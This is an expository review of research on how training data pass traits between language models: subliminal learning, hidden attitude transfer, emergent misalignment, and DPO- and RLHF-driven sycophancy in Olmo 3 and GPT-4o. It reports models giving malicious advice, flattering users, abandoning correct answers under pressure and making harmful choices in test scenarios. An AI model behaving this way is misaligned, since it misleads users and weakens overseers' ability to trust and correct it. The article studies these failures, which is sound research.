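The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and had almost disappeared by rank 512. Neither study found subliminal learning in open models after full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, while Blank, Bhatia and colleagues think that a fully fine-tuned model learns the shift too weakly for the preference to show. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

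Even at rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of its answers when Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt it had seen during training.

Self-play data can meet the shared-initialisation condition exactly, because a developer may train a model on dialogues it wrote itself. Removing every flattering sentence might then not remove the tendency to flatter. This is a guess, because the main experiments used number sequences and favourite animals. The student may also change in ways that a test for the teacher's trait would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can move further towards a different trait than towards its teacher's.

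### Attitudes that pass between model families

When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's output, the effect fell almost to zero. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that students can pick up a teacher's attitude from ordinary text even when they come from a different model family. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to favour a country, person or religion while it answered everyday requests. They then removed the answers that visibly referred to the target and trained several students on the rest.

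With Gemma 3 as the teacher, students from three further model families or generations were tested on two targets. The attitude appeared in 6 to 96 per cent of test answers, depending on the student and the target. It never appeared in students trained on similar data from a teacher without the instruction. Neither filtering nor rewriting the teacher's answers reliably prevented the transfer.

The content of the text may have conveyed the attitude too mildly for most filters to recognise. A teacher instructed to favour the United Kingdom consoled someone whose pet had died with a reply that began "Oh, love, how dreadful." The reply doesn't mention Britain, but it sounds British to a person and probably to any model that has read enough English. The strictest filter caught this example but may have missed fainter ones. A sycophantic teacher could leave similar traces in its choice of words,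 even in answers that contain no praise.

Draganov and colleagues deliberately tried to plant an attitude, and every answer in their main datasets came from the instructed teacher. In another test, the effect depended on the proportion of such answers, not their number, so a small amount of biased text in a large mixed dataset may have a much weaker effect. Each example was also a single request and answer.

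### From narrow errors to a different character

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational in the conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

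In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a reviewer who removes only the most absurd answers may leave the more harmful ones in the data.

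The researchers also compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training and found a feature they call a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

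The insecure code also shows why a character might be involved. The same code suggests a malicious author when a user asked for working software, and a helpful teacher when the conversation is a lesson. In Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), *The Persona Selection Model*, the proposal is that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Each training example then makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. For two possible characters $A$ and $B$ and a dataset $D$ of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, probability theory gives this rule:

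$$\log\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

The first term on the right is how likely each character was before fine-tuning. Every answer then adds a little evidence for one or the other. If someone who praises every question is also more likely to give in during an argument, training on praise alone could make a student model give in more often. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea explains.

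In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on wrong answers in one field scored higher for sycophancy than models trained on correct answers, although the training data were not about sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on severely flawed code, mathematics or medical advice, and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers in each field. They measured sycophancy with DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. The sycophancy score was 34.9 per cent after flawed code and 12.5 per cent after correct code. The scores were 32.6 and 16.3 per cent for mathematics, and 25.6 and 14.0 per cent for medical advice. This is a narrower meaning of sycophancy than usual, since a model that flatters without contradicting its reasoning would pass.

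Pretraining does not seem to protect a model from picking up traits in fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining had given them different rates of misaligned behaviour. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. Pretraining can still determine how a model behaves in situations that fine-tuning does not cover.

### Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts

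In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal account of an experiment that sets these explanations against one another. The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Olmo 3 does not:

- Negative emotion is the average score on a version of the rejection test by Soligo and colleagues.
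- Date confusion is the share of replies in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, measured on 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- The third trait is how often the model makes a particular harmful choice in a contrived workplace scenario.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answered every prompt once. The student in each case was the pretrained checkpoint of Gemini 3 Flash.

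Date confusion and the harmful choice depended mostly on the teacher. Both persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it trained on the original ones, and the results with Kimi and GLM were similar. Even when it noticed the opportunity to make the harmful choice, the student trained on the original answers made it less often than the students of other teachers. That student was slightly less likely to notice the opportunity, but the difference therefore can't be explained only by a less capable student missing it.

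A single round of imitation can weaken one trait and strengthen another. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but made the harmful choice more often.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, but the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Pretraining seems to matter too, since Olmo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same data. Perhaps a model learns little from Olmo's prompts about how to respond to repeated rejection, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Gemini's prompts might also elicit frustrated answers, which the student copies. The team did not test which explanation is right. Of the three traits, negative emotion is the closest to the escalation and hostility that can arise in model-written dialogues. For such traits, the situations that a simulated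 user creates may matter more than which model writes the replies.

#### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team then looked for the prompts responsible for the other two traits. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or the original answer mentioned a date. For the harmful choice, it chose the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. In some runs it replaced the answers to these prompts, and in others it deleted the prompts. The last column of the table is for an invented example.

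| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student | Invented evidence for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | original | present | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| deleted | original | absent | −3 |
| original | Gemini's | absent | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| deleted | Gemini's | present | 3 |

When the rest of the data came from Gemini, replacing 5 to 8 per cent of the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts hardly changed it.

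This can happen if evidence adds up as in the formula for two characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini's answers to the selected prompts contribute 5 units of evidence for a character with the trait, and its other answers together contribute 3. The original answers contribute the same amounts against it. Starting from even odds, deleting the selected prompts from Gemini's data still leaves odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the character. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the original ones gives odds of about 7 to 1 against it, because the student now has examples of a different response to the same prompts. The same arithmetic would work for mild examples that add up, so the result doesn't prove that a character is responsible.

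When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as expected if its cause accumulates. The harmful choice appeared with fewer of Gemini's answers than date confusion did, and it varied more between runs. It increased even when Gemini supplied only 89 of the 10,000 answers, those to safety prompts that at least one of the models had refused. The team suspects that a readiness to role-play causes the harmful choice, but it does not know which features of the data pass on either trait.

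Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, usually by predicting what would happen if a few examples were removed. They can miss a cause that is spread across thousands of answers, because the remaining answers still produce the behaviour. Later experiments that removed some of Olmo's training data had the same problem.

#### Why hidden signals cannot be the only cause

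Two of the traits passed from one model to the other even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initialisations. Subliminal learning normally requires a shared initialisation, so something else must have carried these traits. The students' scores also differed from their teachers', which suggests that students don't simply copy whatever traits the teacher has.

Hidden signals could still add to the effect when a model trains on its own dialogues, and *Phantom Transfer* shows that attitudes too subtle for a filter to catch can pass between unrelated models. A single "Gemini character" does not explain the results either, since negative emotion did not follow the teacher as the other two traits did. Most plausibly, several causes operate at once, and their relative strength depends on the trait.

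The team calls its results preliminary, and sycophancy was not among the traits. One reader of Google DeepMind's study also questioned how specific date confusion is to Google's models. In a quick test, the reader found it in two Gemma models, but not much more often than in a Qwen model.

### How much of the finished model comes from SFT

Developers usually follow SFT with reinforcement learning and other training, which could erase what the student has picked up. For Gemini, this later training seems to change little that matters for safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same Google DeepMind team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own SFT data. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones in tests covering ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, cheating on programming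 tasks and 50,000 real user prompts.

A flaw in Gemini's SFT data is therefore likely to reach users, though the team warns against assuming the same of other model families or future Gemini models. One reader suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, in which case the result would reflect Google's training more than SFT itself. The same reader thought the tests could have missed what reinforcement learning changes. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining, which the comparison cannot show because it included no model without SFT. The alignment tests also used single prompts, so they could have missed any effect of later training on long conversations.

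### Training on whole conversations

Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about dialogues, because they trained a model on multi-turn conversations in which models wrote both sides. Llama 3.1 8B played an AI therapist, and GPT-4o mini played users in 50 kinds of situation. Some users were benign, while others, such as a man with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start drinking again, were biased towards a harmful course. After each conversation, the simulated user rated its satisfaction with the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated of about 20,000 conversations.

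| Share of biased users | Sycophancy score | Deception score, all categories |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 14.0% | 26.9% |
| none | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 37.2% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 37.2% | 36.5% |

Sycophancy rose even without biased users, but the conversations may not be the cause. In the same study, fine-tuning Llama on an ordinary set of instructions and answers raised its score to 27.9 per cent, while the same kind of data lowered a Qwen model's score from 69.8 to 7.0 per cent. Evidently, fine-tuning can change this score a lot even when the data is ordinary.

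Comparing the trained models with one another is more informative. The score rises from 23.3 per cent with no biased users to 37.2 per cent when half are biased. But the percentages suggest a test of only about 43 items, so the difference is roughly six items and could easily be chance. The overall deception score also tends to rise, which makes the trend more believable. A later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes consistently higher dishonesty in models trained on conversations that biased users preferred than in models trained on those that normal users preferred.

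Even if the trend is real, imitation alone would not explain it, because Llama was trained on its own conversations after they had been filtered by satisfaction ratings. Biased users probably gave higher ratings to a therapist who agreed that one drink can't hurt. The study included no model trained on randomly chosen conversations, so its results can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the biased users' messages.

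## How preference pairs pass on sycophancy without showing it

Preference optimisation can make a student more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its training data, even when no example shows an assistant giving in to a user. The clearest evidence comes from Olmo 3, because its developers released the data and a copy of the model from every stage of training.

### Where the DPO loss comes from

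Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on its scores, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

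Here $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with a high reward gain probability, and they gain more when $\beta$ is small. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the formula for the reward turns this into $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm. Developers therefore need no separate reward model. The student's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is high for any response that training has made more probable.

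Training gives the most weight to pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. The loss doesn't include the reason one response is better, so any regular difference between the preferred and rejected responses can help reduce it, including differences the developer never noticed.

### Learning from a difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested what a student learns from such a difference by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed. The student had learned to write more headings,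 and nothing in the pairs limited how many.

The same effect can improve a model using responses from smaller ones. In delta learning, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, with no judge. Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the better of the two Qwen models scored 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, had raised the average to 63.0.

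Olmo 3 used delta learning for about 125,000 of its 260,000 preference pairs, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool written by 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were the multi-turn conversations.

Two models of different sizes differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature of a response, such as the use of bullet points, identifies the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen teacher's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected teacher's, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability

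$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70 per cent of its responses and the other in 30 per cent, guessing which model wrote a response from whether it has bullet points is right 70 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not narrow this gap. Qwen3 32B wrote the longer response in 81.5 per cent of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. Two Olmo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but a simple classifier given only the formatting of their answers to mathematics problems still separated chosen from rejected responses fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

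Curci and colleagues also found that pairs from two fixed models improved students much less than the original data from many models, contrary to the results for Tülu 3. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge helped three of the four students tested. A student's gain from delta learning evidently depends a good deal on the models involved.

### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

The search that found only 11 factual corrections in Olmo 3's preference data was part of a larger study by Blank and colleagues, which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then challenges the answer with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Some messages claim that a textbook or an expert disagrees, but none names another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the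 share of answers that change from right to wrong, averaged over the 11 challenges.

The test used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so a weak model could not look sycophantic just because it knew less. But only 1,032 of the 14,042 questions they started from met that condition, and these were mostly easy ones. The researchers also tried six challenges that named a particular wrong answer:

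| Olmo 3 7B after | Gave in, no answer named | Gave in, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| all stages (released model) | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 35–38% | 98.7% |
| the same, with chosen and rejected reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 98.2% |

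The rate rose from about 12 to 32 per cent at the DPO stage and stayed there. The rise varied greatly with the wording. After DPO, one challenge never changed the model's answer and another changed it on 92 per cent of the questions. When the user named a wrong answer, the model almost always gave in even before DPO, so that test left no room for an increase. (The study gives the delta-learning result as 35 per cent in its text and 38.1 per cent in its full table.)

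### Why the teachers' ratio should predict the student

Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses to the same prompt in unknown order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

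This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything $C$ writes more often than $R$, however rarely either writes it. If $C$ gives in to users at a rate $s_C$ and $R$ at a rate $s_R$, the reward for giving in is roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. With this reward, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the student's original probability of giving in by about $(s_C/s_R)^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, so the student can end up giving in much more often than $C$ does.

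Qwen3 32B gave in on 13.6 per cent of the challenges and Qwen3 0.6B on 0.6 per cent. Before rounding, the first rate is 22.5 times the second, so the log ratio, $\ln 22.5$, is about 3.1. The student trained on this pair gave in 35 per cent of the time, more than either teacher. Reversing the labels changes the log ratio to about −3.1, and the student trained on the reversed labels gave in 0.6 per cent of the time.

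The derivation covers only responses like those in the training pairs, which hardly ever involve a user who objects. Blank and colleagues therefore had to test whether the same log-ratio predicts behaviour in arguments that were not in the student's training data. They trained students on 15 pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families, and the log-ratio explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

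Much of that fit comes from Qwen3 0.6B, a small model that looks very compliant but tends not to give in. Without the pairs involving it, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. Size could also explain the results, since the larger model was usually the more sycophantic one. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so the log-ratio predicted that preferring its responses would make the student less sycophantic. Instead, the student's sycophancy rate rose to 24.5 per cent, and it fell to 6.6 per cent with the labels reversed, as size would predict.

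The Olmo 2 models showed the opposite pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model gave in more often than the 32-billion one (46.4 against 27.1 per cent), and the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses (17.9 per cent) than when the larger one did (11.9 per cent). The teacher's sycophancy therefore seems to affect the student independently of the teacher's size, but 15 pairs are too few to say how much.

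Reversing the labels does not solve the problem. The accuracy of the student that almost never gave in fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent on the full set of questions, partly because it had picked up the small model's wordiness and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

The result did carry over to Tülu 3. Its original DPO stage used a GPT judge and lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B write the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0 per cent. But the same training lowered the rate from 71.4 to 59.7 per cent on the challenges that named a wrong answer, so the student had not simply become more willing to accept whatever a user says.

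### No visible sycophancy in the pairs

Only 4 per cent of Olmo 3's preference data is multi-turn. The single-turn examples could still contain agreement, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 score both responses in all 260,000 pairs for how far they endorsed the user's view, without telling it which one was chosen. About 6 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected responses showed agreement, with a slightly higher rate among the rejected ones.

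On false beliefs, the pairs even favoured disagreement. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for true premises. A developer who checked these data for sycophancy would probably have been reassured.

The researchers also could not find a small set of harmful examples. They used a method based on the model's activations to rank the pairs by their likely contribution to sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. They also tried to pick out the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that most favoured yielding to pressure. With Olmo 3's own training settings, a student trained on these pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

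The rate rose with the amount of delta-learning data, from 14.3 per cent with 10,000 random pairs to 27.3 per cent with 50,000 and 31.1 per cent with 75,000. Since 75,000 pairs produce almost the full effect, a filter that leaves more than that many typical pairs in the data would probably fail. This is consistent with a faint signal spread over most of the data.

Much of the increase comes from the contrast between the two responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3 per cent, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. Six other methods that learn from better and worse responses raised it at least as much as DPO, although one of them left the model unable to give a readable answer to about half the challenges.

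It is still unclear what the student learns from the contrast. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) offers a hint from mathematics, where DPO slightly improved a model whether the chosen answer was right or wrong, even when the rejected answer was right. The pairs must therefore have taught something besides correctness. Perhaps Olmo 3 learned to write more like Qwen3 32B and less like Qwen3 0.6B, and picked up a readiness to reconsider under pressure along with that style. This would resemble how a student can infer a whole character from a few of its habits, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

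### Smaller effects on other tests

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found instead that most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. They tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller SmolLM3 after each stage of training. They used SycEval to challenge the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, a second benchmark to ask for an opinion after the user had given theirs, and *ELEPHANT* to score flattery and evasion in personal advice. For Olmo 3, DPO raised the scores from 60.5 to 63.8, from 79.6 to 81.8 and from 83.9 to 87.9 per cent. Across all models and benchmarks, preference optimisation raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

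The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that Tülu 3's original DPO stage made the model slightly less likely to give in. A user in SycEval may suggest their own answer, as in "I think it's...", and Olmo 3 already gave in to nearly every challenge of that kind before DPO. The large increase appeared only when the user objected without naming an answer. DPO can therefore greatly increase one kind of sycophancy in a model that already shows a lot of another.

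Yang and colleagues found a possible trace of the hidden signal. They identified a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing with the user, and in all three families, chosen responses lay further along it on average than rejected ones. They also point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already been through preference optimisation, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the SFT stage may have come from that earlier training.

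### When the reward favours agreement

A more familiar explanation is that people like to be agreed with, and that a reward model trained on their choices learns to like agreement too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would then make a model more sycophantic. Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that endorse a user's false belief before this training. In the ideal case, where training reaches the solution $\pi^*$ exactly, the share changes by

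$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that endorse the belief, and $m_0$ is the average over responses that don't. With invented values of $p = 0.3$, $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1$, the share rises from 0.3 to 0.39. If the model never endorses the belief to begin with, $p$ is zero and stays zero even if the reward is biased.

When training changes the model only a little, whether it shifts toward endorsing or correcting depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward. This depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer an endorsing response to a correcting one, so counting wins can mislead. Suppose people prefer the endorsing response by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correcting response by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds add up to $9 \times 0.405 - 4.595$, or about −0.95, so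 correction has the higher average reward even though endorsement won nine times.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the answers more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of responses to pick from. On the other prompts, picking the highest-scoring response made the answers less sycophantic.

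Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example, the penalty is $\beta \ln 1.5$, which exactly cancels the advantage and returns the share to 0.3. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps sycophancy from rising, but did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of endorsement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

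This account does not explain the increase in Olmo 3, because that model's preference data favoured correcting false beliefs. Few responses visibly endorsed a false belief, so the penalty would rarely have applied. The account better fits systems that learn from ratings of their own replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained such a system and had to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, and it could also escalate a conversation because it tended towards "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

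OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

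We would expect this if the reward favoured agreement, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the causes. The ratings also came from real users, so the case provides little evidence about preferences that come from models.

OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block them. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change in Olmo 3 either. The model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice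 questions rose from 56.3 to 57.5 per cent during the same stage that more than doubled its tendency to abandon a correct answer.

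## What happens when the loop is repeated over many generations

One round of training can weaken or strengthen a trait, and further rounds could compound the change. In iterated learning, each learner studies the previous learner's output and then produces the examples for the next. Cognitive scientists studied this process before anyone trained language models on each other's text, because they wanted to explain how human languages change as children learn them from people who once learned them too.

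### What the theory predicts

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples, and uses the examples to update the prior to a posterior. It can then choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, or pick the most probable one.

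An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how an assistant should write, "warm" and "plain", and every learner gives warm a prior probability of 0.6. Each learner sees one reply from its predecessor, and the reply matches the predecessor's style 55 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{warm reply}) = \frac{0.55 \times 0.6}{0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.4} \approx 0.65$$

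$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{plain reply}) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.6}{0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.55 \times 0.4} \approx 0.55$$

Learners who choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, end up warm 60 per cent of the time, which matches the prior. They reach that rate almost at once, because a learner turns out warm with probability 0.604 after a warm predecessor and 0.594 after a plain one. Learners who pick the likelier hypothesis are always warm, since both posteriors are above one half, so a mild preference for warmth in each learner makes every learner in the chain warm.

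If the reply matches the predecessor's style 95 per cent of the time, learners who choose at random still end up warm 60 per cent of the time, but they take longer to get there. If the first learner is plain, the chance of a warm learner is 12 per cent after one generation and 53 per cent after ten. Learners who pick the likelier hypothesis now copy the style they see, so their prior stops mattering and, over a long chain, they are warm half the time. With a prior of 0.6, they start copying when replies match the predecessor's style more than 60 per cent of the time.

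Thousands of training dialogues carry far more information than one unreliable reply, so plain imitation should change a trait slowly. Over the generations, the trait also moves towards the prior, whether it starts above or below it. If a developer makes the first model much warmer than its successors are inclined to be, the theory predicts that the warmth will fade.

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the theory to language models and added a filter that rules out some hypotheses. Their main result is that after enough generations the learners become certain of

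$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_{\mathrm{eff}}} P_0(h)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior and $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the set of hypotheses that the filter allows. The learners converge on the allowed hypothesis with the highest prior probability, or at least on one at a local maximum of the prior. The proof assumes that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis. But in the two-style example, such learners simply copy reliable data, so growth seems less certain than Ren and colleagues suggest.

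In most of the experiments, each new "generation" was a model that read its predecessor's examples in its prompt and wrote more, without any change to a model's parameters. In one task the examples were acronyms, and the models favoured acronyms that are also common words. When 4 of the 20 starting examples were common words, the share of common words rose from 20 to 94 per cent. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share at 25 per cent.

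In another task, models including GPT-4 had to infer which objects switch on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and used the instructions to give the models a prior bias, at six different strengths, towards the rule that the screen leaves the light off. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the bias came to dominate at five of the six strengths. It grew less easily when the evidence was strong, as in the example with the two styles.

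*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from the ideal Bayesian learners the theory assumes, and that a chain of them can degenerate instead of settling at the prior. The theory also assumes that every learner has the same prior, which is false when one company trains its model on another's output. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry, what happens among learners with different biases is an open question.

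### Seven traits passed down a line of models

Roe and colleagues tested the loop by retraining models. The traits they studied were sycophancy, bliss, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (learned from risky financial advice), a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. They planted each trait with extreme examples. In one sycophancy example, a user plans to replace all their books with rocks, and the assistant calls this a "genius move".

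The first model in the chain was made by fine-tuning an initial model on a few such examples. It answered a set of questions about work, health and other personal matters, and a fresh copy of the initial model was then trained on the answers. In each later round, another fresh copy was trained on the previous model's answers. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 test questions for the trait, from 1 to 100. A trait counts as amplified if it meets the 15-point threshold in even one generation from the fourth onwards, so a brief rise can count while steady growth of ten points does not.

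Under SFT, the traits mostly stayed level or faded, and the exceptions depended on small changes in the setup. In Qwen3 4B, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Larger datasets did not produce more growth, and the bliss score stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per generation.

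Chance could explain much of this pattern. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with less than two in a sample of 1,000. The next model reproduces that sampling error, and sampling its answers adds another. With small samples, the trait's share therefore drifts from one generation to the next, and in some chains it will drift past the 15-point threshold. This is a simplification, since the models did not copy perfectly, but it fits the finding that growth appeared mainly with small samples.

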